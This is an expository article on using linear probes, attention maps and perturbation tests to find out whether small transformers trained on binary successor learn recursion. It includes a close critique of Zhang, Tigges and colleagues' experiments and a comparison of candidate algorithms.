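# Using linear probes on transformer encoder states to test for recursion depth and pattern matching

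## The successor task, the encoder and the linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of a neural network's input from the network's internal vectors. Researchers train the probe after the network has been trained, and leave the network unchanged. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that property in an easily readable form. Researchers have probed language models, image classifiers, and small networks that learn artificial tasks. An advantage of artificial tasks is that researchers know which algorithms would solve them and can look for traces of each inside the network.

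One such task is adding one to a binary number, which a programmer can write as a recursive function, one that calls itself. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on examples of this task and asked whether the networks had learned anything like the recursion. Among other methods, they used linear probes to look for the depth of the recursion and for which case of the function applies. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) places the same experiment in a wider framework. The probes mostly failed, and what we can conclude from that depends on the details of the task, the network and the probe.

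### Structural recursion and the successor function

A function that calls itself could do so forever. In structural recursion, each call works on a smaller part of the input than the call before, so the function must stop. A typical example is a function that processes a tree by calling itself on the left and right subtrees. Rocq, formerly named Coq, is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. *Well-founded recursion in Rocq* (Pennings, 2025) explains that Rocq accepts only structurally recursive functions by default because it requires every function to terminate. Zhang and colleagues chose structural recursion because it underlies program verification tasks on which symbolic tools still did better than neural networks at the time.

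"Smaller part" has an exact meaning here, which comes from how such languages build their data. A data type consists of a list of constructors, symbols that combine into values. Software Foundations' *Basics*, a textbook chapter on Rocq, defines the natural numbers in unary notation. O stands for zero, and S in front of a number stands for the next number, so three is S (S (S O)). The constructors are only marks and compute nothing. A function gives them meaning by matching on the outermost mark, removing it and working on what remains.

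Binary numbers need three constructors. The symbol 01 is the number one. X0 b is the number b with a zero appended at the low end, which makes 2b, and X1 b is b with a one appended, which makes 2b + 1. Coq's standard library has the same type under the names xH, xO and xI, and its documentation describes xO and xI as ways to add "a new least significant digit". Two is therefore X0 01, three is X1 01, and eleven is X1 X1 X0 01. The head constructor, the outermost symbol, is always the least significant bit. (A comment in Zhang and colleagues' code glosses X1 as a shift to the right. That is a slip, and their text correctly has a shift to the left.)

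The binary successor function s adds one to such a number, by three cases:

- s(01) = X0 01
- s(X0 b) = X1 b
- s(X1 b) = X0 s(b)

The first case turns one into two. In the second case, the number is even, so its lowest bit is zero, and the function flips only that bit. The third case, for odd numbers, is recursive. An odd number is 2b + 1, and adding one gives 2b + 2, which is 2(b + 1). So the function writes a zero as the lowest bit and then adds one to b, which is one symbol shorter, just as we carry a one in school arithmetic. Coq's successor function for binary numbers has the same three cases.

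### From eleven to twelve

Eleven is 1011 in ordinary binary notation. The function computes its successor like this:

1. s(X1 X1 X0 01). The head constructor is X1, so the third case applies. The function writes X0 and calls itself on X1 X0 01, which is five.
2. X0 s(X1 X0 01). The head constructor is X1 again. The function writes a second X0 and calls itself on X0 01, which is two.
3. X0 X0 s(X0 01). Now the head constructor is X0. The function flips it to X1, copies the remaining 01 and stops.
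4. X0 X0 X1 01. This is 1100, or twelve.

The function called itself twice, so the recursion depth of eleven is 2. The two ones at the low end, which became zeros, form the recursive segment. The lowest zero bit is the boundary, where the recursion stops and the function writes a one. Everything above the boundary, here only the symbol 01, is copied to the output unchanged.

Numbers whose bits are all ones behave a little differently because they have no boundary. Seven, for example, is X1 X1 01. The function strips the two X1 symbols, reaches 01 and applies the first case, which gives X0 X0 X0 01, or eight. The output is one symbol longer than the input. Seven has three ones, but the depth is 2 because the final 01 is the base case and needs no further call. For numbers whose bits are not all ones, the depth equals the number of ones at the low end.

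| Number | Natural order | Reverse order | Recursion depth | Successor in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 01 X0 X0 | X0 X0 01 | 0 | X1 X0 01 |
| 5 | 01 X0 X1 | X1 X0 01 | 1 | X0 X1 01 |
| 7 | 01 X1 X1 | X1 X1 01 | 2 | X0 X0 X0 01 |
| 11 | 01 X0 X1 X1 | X1 X1 X0 01 | 2 | X0 X0 X1 01 |
| 13 | 01 X1 X0 X1 | X1 X0 X1 01 | 1 | X0 X1 X1 01 |
| 23 | 01 X0 X1 X1 X1 | X1 X1 X1 X0 01 | 3 | X0 X0 X0 X1 01 |

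Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe their depth label as the number of reductions needed to compute the successor, where a reduction is one unfolding of the function. This number is always one more than the number of self-calls. Eleven, for example, takes three reductions and two self-calls. Switching between the counts only renames the classes, so it does not change a classifier's accuracy, but anyone who rebuilds the labels needs to know which count they have.

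The table shows each number in two orders. Reverse order puts the least significant bit first, as the constructors do, and natural order puts the most significant bit first, as people write numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on each. The order matters because the networks produce their output from left to right. In reverse order, the output begins with the symbols the recursion changes, in the order it changes them. In natural order, the output for eleven is 01 X1 X0 X0, and its second symbol is already the flipped boundary bit, so the network has to locate the boundary before it produces any of the recursive segment.

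The networks received only input-output pairs, not the three-case definition. Zhang and colleagues argue that six well-chosen pairs are enough for a person to work out the rule, but that person already expects a short recursive function and looks for one. A network starts without that expectation, and the pairs do not supply it. Whenever the input contains a zero, a procedure that finds the lowest zero, writes a one there and fills everything below with zeros gives the same answers as the recursion without calling itself. Correct outputs therefore cannot show which procedure a network has learned, which is why its internal states are examined.

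### Encoder states

The networks are encoder-decoder transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The encoder takes the whole input and outputs one vector, called an encoder state, for each input token. The input for eleven has four tokens, so it produces four encoder states. In Zhang and colleagues' default successor model, each state has 128 coordinates. The decoder then generates the output one token at a time.

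The encoder starts from a learned vector for each symbol and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, two in the successor model and six in the original translation model. Each layer has two parts. The first, self-attention, mixes information between tokens. Learned linear maps turn each token's vector into three vectors, called the query, key and value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the input and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. The layer uses them as weights to sum the values. The second part is a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received.

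Every token in the encoder can attend to every other token, so the state for one bit may carry information about the whole number. For instance, the state of the X0 in eleven could encode that two ones lie below it, although the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

A weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so attention alone cannot distinguish 1011 from 1101. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding a positional encoding to each token's starting vector. The encoding is a fixed pattern of sines and cosines with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 · 2π. They chose this pattern because, for any fixed k, the encoding of position p + k is a linear function of the encoding of position p, which they thought would make it easy for the model to learn to attend by relative distance. Zhang and colleagues used the same scheme.

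*Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies the architecture without positional encodings. It proves that, with finite-precision numbers, the network's output depends only on how many tokens of each kind the input contains, counted up to a fixed bound. Eleven and thirteen both consist of two X1s, one X0 and one 01, so such a transformer would have to give both the same answer. But their successors are twelve and fourteen, and their recursion depths are 2 and 1. Any network that gets the successor task right must therefore combine symbols with positions somewhere, and a probe for recursion depth in effect tests for one particular result of that combination.

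Unlike the encoder, the decoder has cross-attention layers, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. The decoder also attends to the tokens it has already generated, but cross-attention is its only access to the input. All its information about eleven must therefore come from those four vectors, which makes the encoder states an obvious place to probe. The encoder may not have located the boundary, however, because states that carried only each symbol and its position would still contain everything needed to find it, and the decoder might do so instead.

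### The linear probe

The method goes back to at least 2015, when researchers first trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). Alain and Bengio independently developed the same idea for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model.

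Their probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is a hidden state of the network, W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b is a vector with one offset per class (not the b that stood for the rest of a number above). Each row of W gives a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, the offset shifts it, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. With states of 128 coordinates and five depth classes, the whole probe has 640 weights and five offsets.

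Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. The network is frozen, so training the probe does not alter the states it measures. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, although too little data or stopping too early can still cause a low score.

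Belinkov's formal definition separates two prediction tasks. The original model maps an input x to an output y, and the probe maps the model's internal representation of x to a different property z. In the successor experiment, x is eleven, y is twelve, and z might be the recursion depth, 2. The network learned from pairs of x and y and never received z. The probe has its own dataset, and its score depends on that dataset, the probe's design and the network. The probe takes a single vector, but the encoder produces four for eleven, one per token. An averaged probe reads the mean of these vectors, and a per-token probe reads each one separately.

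A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum can extract a label from a state, not how much information about the label the state contains. Alain and Bengio found that probes did better at deeper layers, even though processing can only preserve or lose information about a label. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error of a probe for the image's class fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 at the last layer they tested. The later layers had rearranged the information in the pixels so that weighted sums could separate the classes. The paper illustrates the difference with a photograph of a lion next to a printout of the raw file, since a person can quickly interpret only the photograph.

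The same holds for recursion depth. A fixed rule determines the depth from the input tokens, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could recover the tokens and their positions from the encoder states and apply the rule itself. Its success would then reflect the classifier's own ability. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum makes that much harder, so the probe is a better test of whether the encoder has put the depth into a form that a linear classifier can use. If the probe predicts the depth clearly better than the baselines do, the depth is linearly decodable. The baselines are the accuracies someone could reach without the model's computation, for example by always guessing the most common class.

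Probes of this kind are still commonly used. *LPASS* (2025) applies them to language models that detect security flaws in code. It describes the usual setup as one probe after each layer, trained to predict a simple property such as the number of lines in a program.

### Which bit the function matches on

Both papers on the successor task contain a confusing phrase. Zhang and colleagues say their probing experiment aims to find out whether the model implements the recursion by pattern matching "on the most significant bit", and they repeat the wording in 2024. Taken literally, this would be a different experiment, and it could not work. The most significant bit of a positive binary number is always a one, which this encoding writes as the symbol 01, so a classifier would have nothing to tell apart.

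Both papers mean the least significant bit. They define the function as matching on the first character, which is the least significant bit, and the code does the same. The probe's two classes, numbers of the form X0 b and numbers of the form X1 b, also differ in the head constructor. The 2024 paper also labels these classes by whether the computation needs recursion, which is the same distinction because the function calls itself when the head constructor is X1 but not when it is X0. The slip probably comes from the reverse order, which puts the least significant bit where readers of ordinary numerals expect the most significant.

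The function reaches the true most significant bit only when every bit is a one. The recursion then strips away each X1 in turn, arrives at 01 and applies the base case. This happens for 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, one number for each length. For any other input, the function stops at the boundary. The mix-up can still cause errors in practice, because in natural order the head constructor is the last token. Someone who took the phrase literally and trained a per-token probe on the first token's state would be probing the position whose symbol is the same for every number.

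## The experiments that probed a successor model for recursion

The successor experiments came out as a preprint in May 2023. *On The Ability of Transformers To Learn Recursive Patterns*, by Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, has the same abstract and presented the experiments at a workshop of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Zhang and colleagues published a longer version in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2024. It describes the same probes but defines the labels more clearly, explains the reasons for the probes in more detail, and adds an attempt to repair the models' failures.

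### Why they looked for a pattern classifier

A transformer has no mechanism for calling itself, so it cannot contain the successor function as a programmer would write it. Zhang and colleagues therefore needed a description of programs general enough to fit both the function and the transformer. They chose Yuri Gurevich's abstract state machines. Such a machine has a state, which can contain any kind of data, and a finite list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, make this update". A decoder fits this description easily, since its state is the input plus the tokens generated so far, and each step adds one token. One of its rules might be to produce the end-of-sequence symbol if the output is complete.

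In the recursive version of these machines, a running program can start another program, with its own state and copy of the rules, and wait for it to finish. For example, the successor function applied to eleven starts a copy for five, which starts a copy for two. A program makes such a call only when a condition holds, which for the successor function is that the head constructor is X1.

The training pairs do not contain that condition, so the training objective does not reward a network for having it. But Zhang and colleagues argue that when they cannot recover a network's whole program, they can still check whether it contains something that could serve as the condition, which they call a pattern classifier. They treat having one as necessary for the network's procedure to be recursive, so they used a probe to separate X0 b from X1 b. A negative result was supposed to count against recursion,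 but a positive result would have been weak evidence for it on its own, since any procedure that gets successors right has to treat even and odd numbers differently at some point.

Their reason for probing recursion depth was looser. A network might have turned the recursion into a sequential procedure, and they thought such a procedure "might exhibit indications of tracking the depth of recursion".

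### The four models

Zhang and colleagues trained encoder-decoder transformers with two encoder layers, two decoder layers, two attention heads per layer and 128-dimensional vectors. The decoder always took the most probable next token, and an output counted as correct only if every token was right. They chose this architecture after four-layer networks with only an encoder or only a decoder did worse on strings longer than those in training.

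The training set consisted of the numbers from 1 to n, with 131,072 as the largest n. (The paper describes 131,072 as a 17-bit string, but it is 2 to the power of 17, so it has 18 bits.) The paper notes that using consecutive numbers makes the depths very uneven. By simple counting, half of the numbers are even and have depth 0, about a quarter have depth 1, and each further depth is about half as common as the one before.

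Transformers often fail at positions they did not encounter in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore put a random amount of padding in front of each input, so that the same bit appeared at many positions, and required the model to reproduce the padding as well as the number. The padding seems to have been essential. In a preliminary experiment on reversing strings, they trained on lengths from 10 to 37 and tested up to 50, and without padding the model struggled with the longer strings.

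They also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network's weights. They multiplied the original transformer's schedule by a constant C, which is 1 or 0.1 in the probed models. In that schedule, the rate rises during a warm-up period and then falls with the square root of the number of steps. The formula printed in both papers multiplies by the square root of the vector width, whereas Vaswani and colleagues divide by it. For a width of 128, anyone rebuilding the models from the printed formula would get a rate 128 times higher than with the original one. Zhang and colleagues write that they followed the original, so the printed exponent is probably missing its minus sign.

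The 2024 paper's short program for generating the data also contains a mistake. It compares the first symbol of the input with a list containing that symbol, and the two are never equal in Python. As printed, the program would return the right answer for 01 and nothing for every other number.

### The probe results

The two bit orders and the two values of C give four models. For each, Zhang and colleagues averaged each input's encoder states and trained one linear classifier to predict whether the number has the form X0 b or X1 b, and another to predict its recursion depth. They also trained per-token probes for depth on the encoder states and on the output of the final decoder layer. The table shows all their results from 2023, with accuracy on the probe's training data before the slash and on its test data after the slash.

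| Model | Recursion needed, averaged encoder states | Depth, averaged encoder states | Depth, per-token encoder states | Depth, per-token decoder states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order, C = 1 | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| Natural order, C = 0.1 | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.62 / 0.52 (doubtful) | 0.62 / 0.53 |
| Reverse order, C = 1 | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.47 / 0.37 |
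| Reverse order, C = 0.1 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.33 / 0.23 | 0.44 / 0.32 |

The averaged probes did badly. Their test accuracy was 0.51 to 0.66 on the binary question of whether the input needs recursion, and 0.13 or 0.14 on depth in all four models. They could not separate even their own training examples, so poor generalisation alone does not explain the low test accuracy.

The natural-order model with C = 1 has a test accuracy of 0.66, almost as high as its training accuracy. In the other three models, the test accuracy is at least 0.10 lower than the training accuracy. The natural-order model may represent the head constructor more clearly than the others, but the difference could also be noise, because Zhang and colleagues give only one value per model and no spread over repeated runs.

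Depth was easier to predict from single tokens, especially in the decoder. The decoder probes reached 0.54 and 0.53 in natural order, compared with 0.37 and 0.32 in reverse order. The encoder probes scored between 0.23 and 0.25 in three of the models.

The fourth encoder entry, 0.62 and 0.52 for the natural-order model with C = 0.1, is roughly twice the accuracy of the other three. It looks like a copying error, because the same pair of numbers appears for this model in the table of averaged results, under the question of whether recursion is needed. If the entry is genuine, however, the model's encoder carried about as much information on depth as its decoder, which contradicts the 2023 paper's claim about encoders. The paper does not comment on this. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues show the results as charts and repeat that the encoder states contain no information on the current depth, without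 mentioning an exception.

### What the two papers leave open about the probes

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many depth classes there were, how often each class occurred, or how many examples they used to train and test the probes, so we can't interpret the depth accuracy of 0.14. If they sampled the numbers for the probe the same way as the training numbers, always answering "depth 0" would be right about half the time, and the probe did far worse than that. If they balanced the classes, 0.14 could be close to chance.

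The two papers also do not specify whether the average included the vectors of the padding tokens, which would have diluted the information about the number itself. The 2024 paper describes the per-token probes in terms of the "current depth" at a token, which makes sense inside the recursive segment. In the input for eleven, for example, the two low X1 tokens belong to successive calls. But neither paper gives a rule for labeling the tokens above the boundary, which the function copies without examining. A probe's score could depend heavily on whether those tokens are labeled with a depth of zero, with the depth at which the recursion stopped, or not at all.

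A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues confused recursion depth with position. In 2023, they trained the per-token probes to predict depth, and then concluded that the encoder states "do not possess positional information". But a state could contain a token's symbol and its position perfectly and still not contain the depth. For example, 23 and 13 in reverse order are X1 X1 X1 X0 01 and X1 X0 X1 01. The third token is X1 in both, but in 23 it belongs to the recursive segment and becomes a zero, while in 13 it lies above the boundary and the function copies it. The encoder receives positional encodings directly, and its layers add to its vectors rather than replacing them, so it would be surprising if the positions had disappeared. A probe for position would have tested this, but Zhang and colleagues did not train one.

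The 2024 paper corrects the sentence about the per-token results, which now refers to the current depth of recursion, but a few lines later it still mentions the encoder's "absence of positional information". Its discussion of the per-token probes also cites the wrong chart, the panel for the averaged depth probe. The captions are correct, so readers can rely on them.

### Recursion heads

The authors learned more from their other methods than from the probes. They started by plotting attention maps, which show how strongly each token attends to every other token. In the last decoder layer they found what they call a recursion head, an attention head that specialises in the recursive cases.

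In natural order, the head starts attending to the last bit before the output changes from X1 to X0, and keeps attending mostly to that bit until the end. In reverse order, it attends to X1 tokens that the decoder has already produced. The first X1 in a reverse-order output is the flipped boundary bit, so it marks where the decoder should stop writing zeros and start copying. The encoder's attention pattern is simpler, with tokens attending to other tokens of the same kind.

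In natural order, the recursion head also depended on the learning rate. It appeared when C was close to 1 but not when C was small. The models with a small C followed the pattern less reliably on long sequences. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the training data to numbers of depth 3 or less, the small-C model lost more test accuracy than the model with C close to 1, although both were nearly perfect in training. The restriction did little harm to the reverse-order models at either learning rate.

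In 2023 the authors took this as a sign that different learning rates may lead to different algorithms. In 2024 they wrote more cautiously that the learning rate affects how precisely the model executes its algorithm. The probe results fit the 2024 claim better. In natural order the decoder probe scored 0.54 with C = 1 and 0.53 with C = 0.1, so any depth information it picked up was present with or without a clear recursion head.

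### The perturbation tests

Attention maps only show correlations. A head may attend to a token that has no effect on the output. To test for causes, the researchers changed the decoder's input during generation. They inserted, removed or flipped tokens in the partial output, and swapped positional encodings between tokens.

In natural order, the decoder relied on positions more than on symbols. The model could still produce the rest of the sequence correctly after its partial output was corrupted. But moving the positional encoding of the bit just before the recursive segment to a random location made the model write an X1 at the next step and follow it with X0s, as though the recursive segment began there. A similar swap involving the position just before the end-of-sequence symbol made it stop at once.

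From this they rebuilt the natural-order algorithm as follows:

1. Work out from the input how long the output will be and where the part that can be copied ends.
2. Copy that part.
3. Write a single X1.
4. Write X0s until the final position, and stop.

For 23, which is 01 X0 X1 X1 X1 in natural order, the procedure copies 01, writes X1 and then writes three X0s, giving 01 X1 X0 X0 X0, or 24. It makes no recursive calls and does not need to examine the ones individually. It needs only two positions, where copying ends and where the output ends.

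The reverse-order algorithm is different:

1. Work out from the input where the first X1 of the output belongs.
2. Write X0s up to that place, and then the X1.
3. Once the output contains an X1, copy the rest of the input.

To test the last step, Zhang and colleagues replaced X0 tokens in the recursive part of the output with X1, one position at a time, excluding the last. For the number 23, the correct output in reverse order is X0 X0 X0 X1 01. Suppose the model has written X0 X0 and we change the second X0 to X1. A model that keeps checking the input for the boundary would ignore the change and continue with X0 X1 01. A model that uses an X1 in its own output to detect the end of the recursion would instead copy X1 X0 01 from the input. In 93.15% of cases, the models copied the remaining tokens without mistakes. In the other cases, they began by writing X1 tokens but went wrong after a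 few steps.

This is fairly strong evidence that the reverse-order decoder uses its own output to decide when to copy. It doesn't show how the model finds the place for the first X1, and the paper reports no perturbation that tests that step. The pseudocode is not much help, since it has the encoder look for the "first X1" of the input, which is the wrong place if taken literally. In 23, the first X1 of the input is the first token, while the first X1 of the output belongs at the fourth, where the input has its lowest zero. The phrase presumably refers to the position of the first X1 in the output.

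In 2024, Zhang and colleagues described the learned algorithm as "decidedly non-recursive". This is hard to dispute for natural order, where moving a positional encoding was enough to move the start of the recursive segment. For reverse order, it depends more on what counts as recursive. A procedure that writes zeros until it reaches the boundary, then writes a one, and then copies will produce the same symbols in the same order as the three-case function, and an X1 in the output marks the point where the function stops calling itself. A programmer might describe the procedure as the same function written as a loop. The remaining difference is that the rebuilt procedure finds the boundary from the whole input, while the function checks one bit per call, and that step has not been tested.

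### Failures on numbers whose bits are all ones

The rebuilt natural-order algorithm needs a boundary to turn into an X1, but numbers such as 7 and 15 have none. One can see this flaw without running the model.

Zhang and colleagues found that the natural-order models failed on these numbers every time but were nearly perfect on others. The model apparently applies its usual procedure of locating the position just before the recursive segment, but that position now lies in the padding in front of the number. They report that X1 and 01 are both candidates for the first token, and that the model outputs 01 but then stops one token too early. For 7, which is 01 X1 X1, the correct output is 01 X0 X0 X0, but an error of this kind would give 01 X0 X0, which is 4.

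In the models with C = 1, 91% of all failures consisted of one missing X0. The 2023 abstract's claim to correctly predict 91% of failure cases comes from this figure. The result is impressive for a reconstruction based on perturbations, because the algorithm implies both that an error will occur and what form it will take, and no probe in either paper led to a prediction that specific.

The training data made the flaw easy to miss. Only 17 of the numbers from 1 to 131,072 are all ones in binary. A model that got all 17 wrong and everything else right would still have a training accuracy above 99.98%, so there was little pressure to learn the base case.

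In 2024, Zhang and colleagues retrained models with extra copies of two kinds of edge case to see whether more examples would help: all-ones numbers, where the last step of the recursion is on 01, and numbers such as 5, 11 and 23, where it is on X0 01. They tested the models on random strings of 18 to 41 bits and on edge cases that were not in the training set. The extra copies clearly improved results on edge cases in both orders and hardly affected other numbers. Amplifying the training signal from edge cases without adding copies made the models worse on ordinary numbers. The failure was therefore at least partly due to the training distribution, and a differently trained model of the same size might have different internal states. Zhang and colleagues do not report any probes of the retrained models.

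They also remark that one cannot identify such edge cases in advance, because doing so requires understanding the algorithm the model has learned. That seems too strong for this task. The all-ones numbers are exactly those that end in the base case of the function, so anyone who read the definition and counted how often each case occurs could have suspected that they would be edge cases.

### Conflicting evidence about the encoder

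The authors also plotted the hidden states with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that vectors that are close together stay close together. They coloured the tokens of recursive segments red and all others blue. From the plots they concluded that the encoder distinguishes recursive from non-recursive segments, that the first decoder layer recognises symbols, and that cross-attention passes on the encoder's information about where the recursion starts and where the sequence ends. (The caption of the last plot gives its data as the output of the decoder's second self-attention, so it is not quite clear which vectors it shows.)

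The plot seems to conflict with the probe results, which showed almost nothing in the encoder. Both results could hold, because a token's state could indicate that it lies in the recursive segment without indicating how deep it is. But a simpler explanation is that the encoder is only distinguishing the three symbols. The recursive segment of the input consists only of X1 tokens, while the other tokens include every X0 and every 01, so distinguishing the symbols would already separate most of the blue points from the red ones. The informative comparison would be between X1 tokens inside the segment and X1 tokens above the boundary, but the paper does not report one.

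The rebuilt algorithms also conflict with the statement that the encoder states lack positional information. In the natural-order pseudocode, the encoder recognises the start of the recursion and the end of the sequence, and passes both positions to the decoder. In the reverse-order version, the encoder finds the place for the first X1. If these accounts are right, the encoder states must contain rather sophisticated positional information. But Zhang and colleagues made all their changes on the decoder side. They inferred the encoder's part in the algorithm and did not test it, so the decoder may locate the boundary instead.

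For tree traversal, the other task in both papers, the researchers tested individual attention heads. They ran the model on an input with one token flipped, replaced one head's activity with its activity from the run on the original input, and measured how far this restored the original answer. Restoring cross-attention heads had a large effect, while restoring individual encoder heads had almost none. There is no comparable test for the successor models, and the researchers did not train probes on the tree models, so no single network has both kinds of evidence.

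### The authors' conclusion and its support

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the probes that the model "does not explicitly exhibit evidence" of a recursive algorithm based on pattern matching or on tracking depth. In 2024 they make the stronger claim that models trained to approximate recursive functions learn non-recursive programs and therefore fail on edge cases.

The stronger claim rests on the perturbations and the model's errors. When the researchers changed positions and tokens, the outputs changed as the rebuilt algorithms imply, and the natural-order algorithm accounts for the errors on all-ones numbers. This argument does not depend on the probes in either paper. The probes add the claim that the encoder does not represent the head constructor or the depth in a form that a linear classifier can read, and no other experiment on the successor task supports that claim. The researchers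 acknowledge that the natural-order decoder is an exception in the probe results. The test accuracy of 0.54 fits well with their finding that this decoder tracks positions closely, since the distance from the start of the recursive segment is closely related to the current depth.

Another experiment in the 2024 paper helps interpret the failure to find a pattern classifier. Zhang and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models to carry out a single step of the successor function. The input contains an extra symbol, S, that marks where the function has reached. The model turns S X0 into X1, S X1 into X0 S, or S 01 into X0 01, and leaves everything else unchanged. They report accuracies above 99% in both orders, including on strings up to 20 symbols longer than those in training. Small transformers can therefore learn to match on constructors when a symbol marks the relevant position.

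The authors also sketch a proof that a single layer is enough for one step. Attention brings each token together with its neighbour, and the feed-forward network replaces the pairs that match one of the cases. Stacking such layers gives a transformer that follows the recursion literally, but it needs D layers for a number of depth D. The probed encoders had two layers and were trained on numbers with depths of up to 16, so they could have followed the recursion this way only on the shallowest inputs. The authors point out that a transformer can also be built to compute the whole successor, up to a fixed length, by searching for the run of ones at the low end, which doesn't need a layer for every call.

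## What each candidate algorithm would leave in the hidden states

A non-recursive program for adding one could also use the head constructor or the recursion depth, or produce them as by-products. Zhang and colleagues probed for both without working out which other programs would do so. A probe result favours one algorithm only if the rival algorithms would lead to a different result. Before training any probe, it therefore helps to list the rivals, the variables each would compute, and where in the network those variables should appear.

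Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, probed a transformer for the intermediate values of a formula. The transformer receives three numbers, N, B and D, and has to report the coefficient of B^D in the base-B expansion of N, which is N divided by B^D, rounded down and then reduced modulo B. For N = 27, B = 2 and D = 2, the rounded quotient is 6 and the answer is 0. A network that works through the formula in stages would compute the rounded quotient before the answer. Linear probes did decode the intermediate values, which made a staged calculation plausible, but a network can represent a value without using it to get the answer.

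The successor task has no single formula of this kind, and there are at least four candidates.

### Four ways to add one

The number 27 is a good example because it has ones on both sides of its boundary. In reverse order it is X1 X1 X0 X1 01. Its recursion depth is 2, and its successor, 28, is X0 X0 X1 X1 01. The table shows what each candidate would compute at each token.

| Candidate and its variable | X1 | X1 | X0 | X1 | 01 |
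|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion: self-calls made on reaching this token | 0 | 1 | 2 | not reached | not reached |
| Counter: ones counted so far from the low end | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boundary search: is this the lowest zero? | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Carry flag: are all lower bits one? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

**Recursion.** A recursive procedure must track which token is currently the head constructor and what remains to be done when the inner call returns. Programs usually keep the remaining work on a stack. Here, every unfinished call has the same step left, putting an X0 at the low end, so a count of unfinished calls can replace the stack.

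Whether the network needs even that number depends on the output order. In reverse order, a caller's X0 comes before the result of the call it makes, so the decoder could carry out one call per output token with nothing left to do on the return. At each step it would need the head constructor of the remaining number and whether the recursion has stopped, but not the depth. In natural order, the result of the innermost call comes first and the X0s come last. The decoder would have to track how many X0s it still has to output, and a probe on its states should recover a count that falls by one with each X0.

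In the two-layer encoder, recursion would look like a marker that moves up one token per layer and stops after about two calls. But seven-eighths of all numbers have a depth of at most 2, so a probe dataset with the same mix of depths as the training data would hardly reveal this limit.

A **counter** starts at the low end and adds one for every X1 until it meets a different symbol. It then writes that many X0s, changes the boundary to X1 and copies the rest. The running count should appear on the tokens of the recursive segment, and the total on the boundary token or wherever the decoder collects it. The total equals the recursion depth for every number.

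**Boundary search.** A network can also look for the lowest zero directly. An attention head could do this by giving its highest score to the X0 nearest the low end, without going through the X1s below it. The algorithms that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt from their perturbation tests are of this type. The main variable is the position of the boundary. In natural order, the decoder also needs the position where the output ends.

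The search could happen in the encoder or in the decoder, through cross-attention. If the encoder does it, the boundary token's state should differ from the states of other X0 tokens, or other tokens should carry a copy of the boundary's position. If the decoder does it, an encoder probe for depth should fail even though the model solves the task.

**Carry flag.** The last candidate treats each bit separately. A bit's flag is on if all lower bits are one, so the lowest bit's flag is always on. The procedure flips every bit whose flag is on and copies the others. If the flag is on at 01, the output also needs an extra symbol. Each token holds a yes-or-no flag and doesn't need to hold a count or the position of the boundary.

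Networks trained on addition have learned something like this. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that in two-layer encoder-only models the first layer mostly adds the digits in the same position. Second-layer attention then determines which positions need a carried one, and the final feed-forward block adds it. A successor model has no pairs of digits to add, so its flags could appear a layer earlier. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports small models that first compute a carry for each digit position separately, then combine these into carries that account for lower digits. These models had the most difficulty with long chains of carries, which are the equivalent of deep recursion in addition.

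In a decoder, the position probed also matters, because the model predicts each token from the state at the previous position. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) studies a transformer trained on multiplication that writes a space before each digit, so the paper looks for the carry in the state of the space rather than that of the digit. Likewise, finding out how a successor model's decoder chose the third output symbol requires probing the state at the second.

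### Where the predictions coincide

A probe that decodes "recursion needed" recovers only the lowest input symbol. All four candidate algorithms use this symbol, so the result does not favor any of them.

Depth looks more informative, but a network can make it readable without ever counting. In natural order, 27 is 01 X1 X0 X1 X1. Its last token is at position 5 and its boundary at position 3, and the difference is the depth, 2. Suppose that a state h contains both positions linearly, so that one weighted sum u·h gives the last position and another, v·h, gives the boundary position. Then

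(u − v)·h = depth

and this is again a weighted sum. It also works for a probe that chooses between depth classes, by a short calculation that comes from none of the papers. Write d for the true depth and give class k the score

2k(u − v)·h − k² = 2kd − k² = d² − (d − k)²

The score is highest when k equals d, so a linear probe would classify depth perfectly if a boundary search brought the two positions together in one state. In practice the fit would be rougher, because the models encode positions as sine and cosine waves. But over a few dozen positions, the slowest of these waves are almost straight lines, so a weighted sum of them can approximate a position well.

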